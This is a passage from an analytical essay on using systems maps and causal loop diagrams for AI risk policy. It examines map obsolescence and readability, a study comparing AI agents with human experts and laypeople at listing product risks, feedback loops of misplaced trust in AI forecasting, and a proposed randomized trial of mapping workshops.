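If 2 percent of a map's arrows went out of date each month, 30 percent would be out of date by the end of an 18-month project. The true rate is unknown, but studies of AI age quickly. Pilditch cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 forecast less accurately than people, but that result shows little about the systems available three years later. Fröhling and colleagues simulated participants with GPT-4.1 mini, partly because it cost about 75 times less per run than GPT-5, and companies have since released much stronger models than either.

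Causal links can stay true after the facts around them change. Competitive pressure weakened a safety measure at Uber in 2018 and, according to the Financial Times's sources, shortened tests at OpenAI in 2025, although the technology was completely different. A map containing only the link from competitive pressure to weaker safety measures would still be useful, while a list of how many weeks each company spends on testing would need constant revision.

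Some links do change in strength, however. A panel in 2023 could reasonably have drawn a weak arrow from AI capability to the speed of AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this arrow should now be much stronger, at least for one company. Organisers could write a date and a source beside each arrow, then ask the panel each quarter to review only the arrows affected by new evidence. Each review would take an afternoon, but somebody would have to keep paying for them after the original report came out.

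### Large maps often make sense only to their makers

The designers who ran the card workshop say that systems maps can be overwhelming and often make sense only to the people who made them. Their example is the obesity map from the British government's Foresight programme, a well-known diagram that connects more than a hundred factors. Readers who did not attend the workshops cannot tell which of its many lines matter.

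Public Policy Design describes how the designers printed 150 findings about farming and the countryside on separate cards. Officials swapped cards to get to know the evidence, then took turns adding them to their group's map. The designers then merged the groups' maps and divided the result into eight smaller, connected ones. They called these "system stories" and turned them into simple animations. They also avoided the term "system mapping", which newcomers can find technical or alienating.

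Participants' comments were favourable, but the designers do not report testing whether other officials understood the stories. Dividing a map into stories can also hide some of its loops. If someone split the race diagram into a company story, with race pressure, testing time and the rival's capability, and a government story, with incidents and regulation, the company story would contain the reinforcing loop. But both balancing loops pass through both stories, so neither story would show them, and an official who read only the company story would conclude that nothing restrains the race. Giving each important loop its own story would be safer, even if some factors then appear in several.

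Organisers could measure the map's readability with little effort by showing it to people who had no part in making it and asking them how stricter regulation would affect incidents, and by which paths. If most of them cannot answer, the map is not ready to inform a decision, even if its makers learned a lot from drawing it.

### AI agents, experts and laypeople

These weaknesses make it tempting to hand the work to AI. Fröhling and colleagues tested part of that idea with the *Futures Wheel*, a brainstorming method that traces the consequences of one development, then the consequences of those, and so on. They applied it to a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a griefbot and the assisted-dying app.

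Fröhling and colleagues had six AI agents, with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, work separately on each product. The agents listed immediate consequences, then consequences of those, then effects on society as a whole. The researchers repeated the process 30 times per product. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product. After software removed the benefits and duplicates, 27 to 47 distinct risks remained.

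For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used an online version of the wheel, some of them with AI assistance. Without that assistance, the experts produced 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. Another 290 experts then rated the risks without knowing their source. Of these, 170 rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the human ones. Seven senior specialists, whom Fröhling and colleagues call domain leaders, also rated risks and gave interviews.

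The expert raters judged 93 percent of the agents' risks to be systemic, and the leaders about 75 percent. For the risks that people identified without AI, the share was usually between 12 and 43 percent, although it reached 100 percent for the experts' risks from the assisted-dying app. Raters found the risks identified by people less novel than the agents' but more likely and more severe.

The study does not show that agents would outperform a panel, because every human participant worked alone. Members of a panel could have corrected and extended each other's ideas. The study also provides little evidence about feedback. A Futures Wheel branches outwards from its centre, so neither the agents nor the people had a natural way to record a consequence that affects its own cause.

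A long list of risks can also be inaccurate. Suppose a product has 40 real risks. Agents propose 40, of which 20 are real, while experts propose 10, of which 8 are real. The agents have found half of the real risks and the experts a fifth, but half of the agents' suggestions are false alarms. The longer list is better if checking a suggestion takes little effort and missing a risk would do serious harm. Fröhling and colleagues cannot say how accurate their lists were, because they collected opinions about the risks and did not compare them with later events. They had no other choice for products that hardly exist yet.

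The agents' lists may be worse than they look. At least three of the 31 entries in the published griefbot list are about excess demand for mental health services, even though the software had already removed duplicates. The leaders rejected some risks because they would apply to any AI product, and others because the product could hardly cause them. One leader asked whether a collapse of social cohesion could really be traced to griefbots.

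Long chains can sound more convincing than they should, because a vivid intermediate step can make an outcome seem likelier to a reader even though each added step can only make that path less likely. If each of three steps has a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 22 percent chance. The agents reached their risks through three rounds of consequences, yet the expert raters gave those risks an average likelihood of at least 3.57 out of 5 for every product.

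The agents' list also had gaps, with no environmental risks and few technical ones. The leaders added 19 risks of their own, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the risk that a child might tell a toy about being abused and no adult would ever find out. This suggests dividing the work as Fröhling and colleagues recommend, with agents broadening the list and people judging it. It would be sensible for the people to write their own list first, as the SysRisk experts did, so that the agents' list does not determine which risks they think about.

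### How convenient tools invite misplaced trust

Pilditch warns that relying on AI for such judgements could itself become a structural risk. In the central example, a government organisation asks a language model to forecast world politics. The forecasts sound plausible, and nobody notices the errors because the real outcomes are distant and have many causes. Analysts come to trust the tool more, so they use it more and practise their own forecasting less, which makes them worse at spotting its mistakes.

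A causal loop diagram would show this as use of AI →(−) analysts' skill →(+) errors they detect →(−) trust in AI →(+) use of AI. The two minus arrows make the loop reinforcing. Pilditch adds that widespread use pressures other organisations to adopt the tools to avoid falling behind, and that better-written answers can raise trust even if they are no more accurate.

A balancing loop could oppose this one, since more use also produces more errors for people to find. Pilditch mentions a lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. That error was found because other people in a court case can look up the citations. Nobody can check an arrow from race pressure to regulation that way, so the balancing loop is weak in mapping.

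Pilditch's evidence that AI reasons poorly under uncertainty dates from 2023, and the argument would be weaker if current systems forecast better than analysts. Part of it would still hold, because organisations that share an adviser also share its mistakes. If three governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a crisis, the chance that all three misjudge it is 0.1 percent. If they all follow one AI system that is wrong 5 percent of the time, each government is wrong less often, but the chance that all three are wrong together rises to 5 percent.

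Fröhling and colleagues describe a related concern, "meta-systemic risk", in which tools for anticipating harm could make some ways of describing harm seem normal and crowd out others. Their agents wrote in management language, such as "compliance costs", while laypeople wrote that people could die or lose their jobs. A map built from the agents' list might therefore include several factors for regulatory burden and none for unprotected children.

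### Mapping for shared understanding

Defenders of mapping can grant much of this and reply that forecasting was never the main purpose. People who draw a map together have to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken, and they may discover that they have been using the same word to mean different things. The leaders in Fröhling and colleagues' study also said that identifying risks together helps people align their views and take responsibility for the decisions that follow, which a finished list from a machine would not do. An analyst at the card workshop said the exercise had shown how much the programme had already learned, and that the task now was to settle priorities.

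This defence is plausible and answers several of the premises. An incomplete map can still reveal that two departments disagree about an arrow, and outsiders do not need to understand the map if its value lies in the conversation. But the defence cannot justify publishing a ranking of leverage points, because a ranking is a claim about the world, not about what the participants learned.

The benefit also needs its own evidence. Booth Sweeney and Sterman wrote in 2000 that claims for systems thinking had outstripped the research testing them. Doyle (1997) had made the same complaint in *The Cognitive Psychology of Systems Thinking*, adding that a lack of controlled studies does not mean that people who perceive improvements are wrong. Comments from satisfied participants cannot settle the question, because people may enjoy the exercise without learning anything.

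A fair test would randomly assign officials to a mapping workshop or to an ordinary discussion of the same length, with the same evidence. Before and after the session, each official would answer alone whether each of 20 causal links exists, what its sign is, and how confident they are. If average agreement rose from 60 to 80 percent with mapping and from 60 to 78 percent with discussion, mapping would have added only 2 percentage points to the gain from discussion alone.

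A group can agree and still be wrong, so the 20 links should include some that good evidence has already settled. If mapping raised confidence on those links without raising accuracy, it would have done harm. To check whether the workshop exposed hidden assumptions, researchers could ask participants to write down their reasons for a policy beforehand, then count how many they later revised and record why. A follow-up after six months would show whether the officials still remembered the disagreements and whether any decision had changed.

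The trial could include a third group that only receives the finished map. If that group learned as much as the people who drew it, organisers could run one workshop and circulate the result. If it learned almost nothing, the officials who will make the decision would need to help draw the map.
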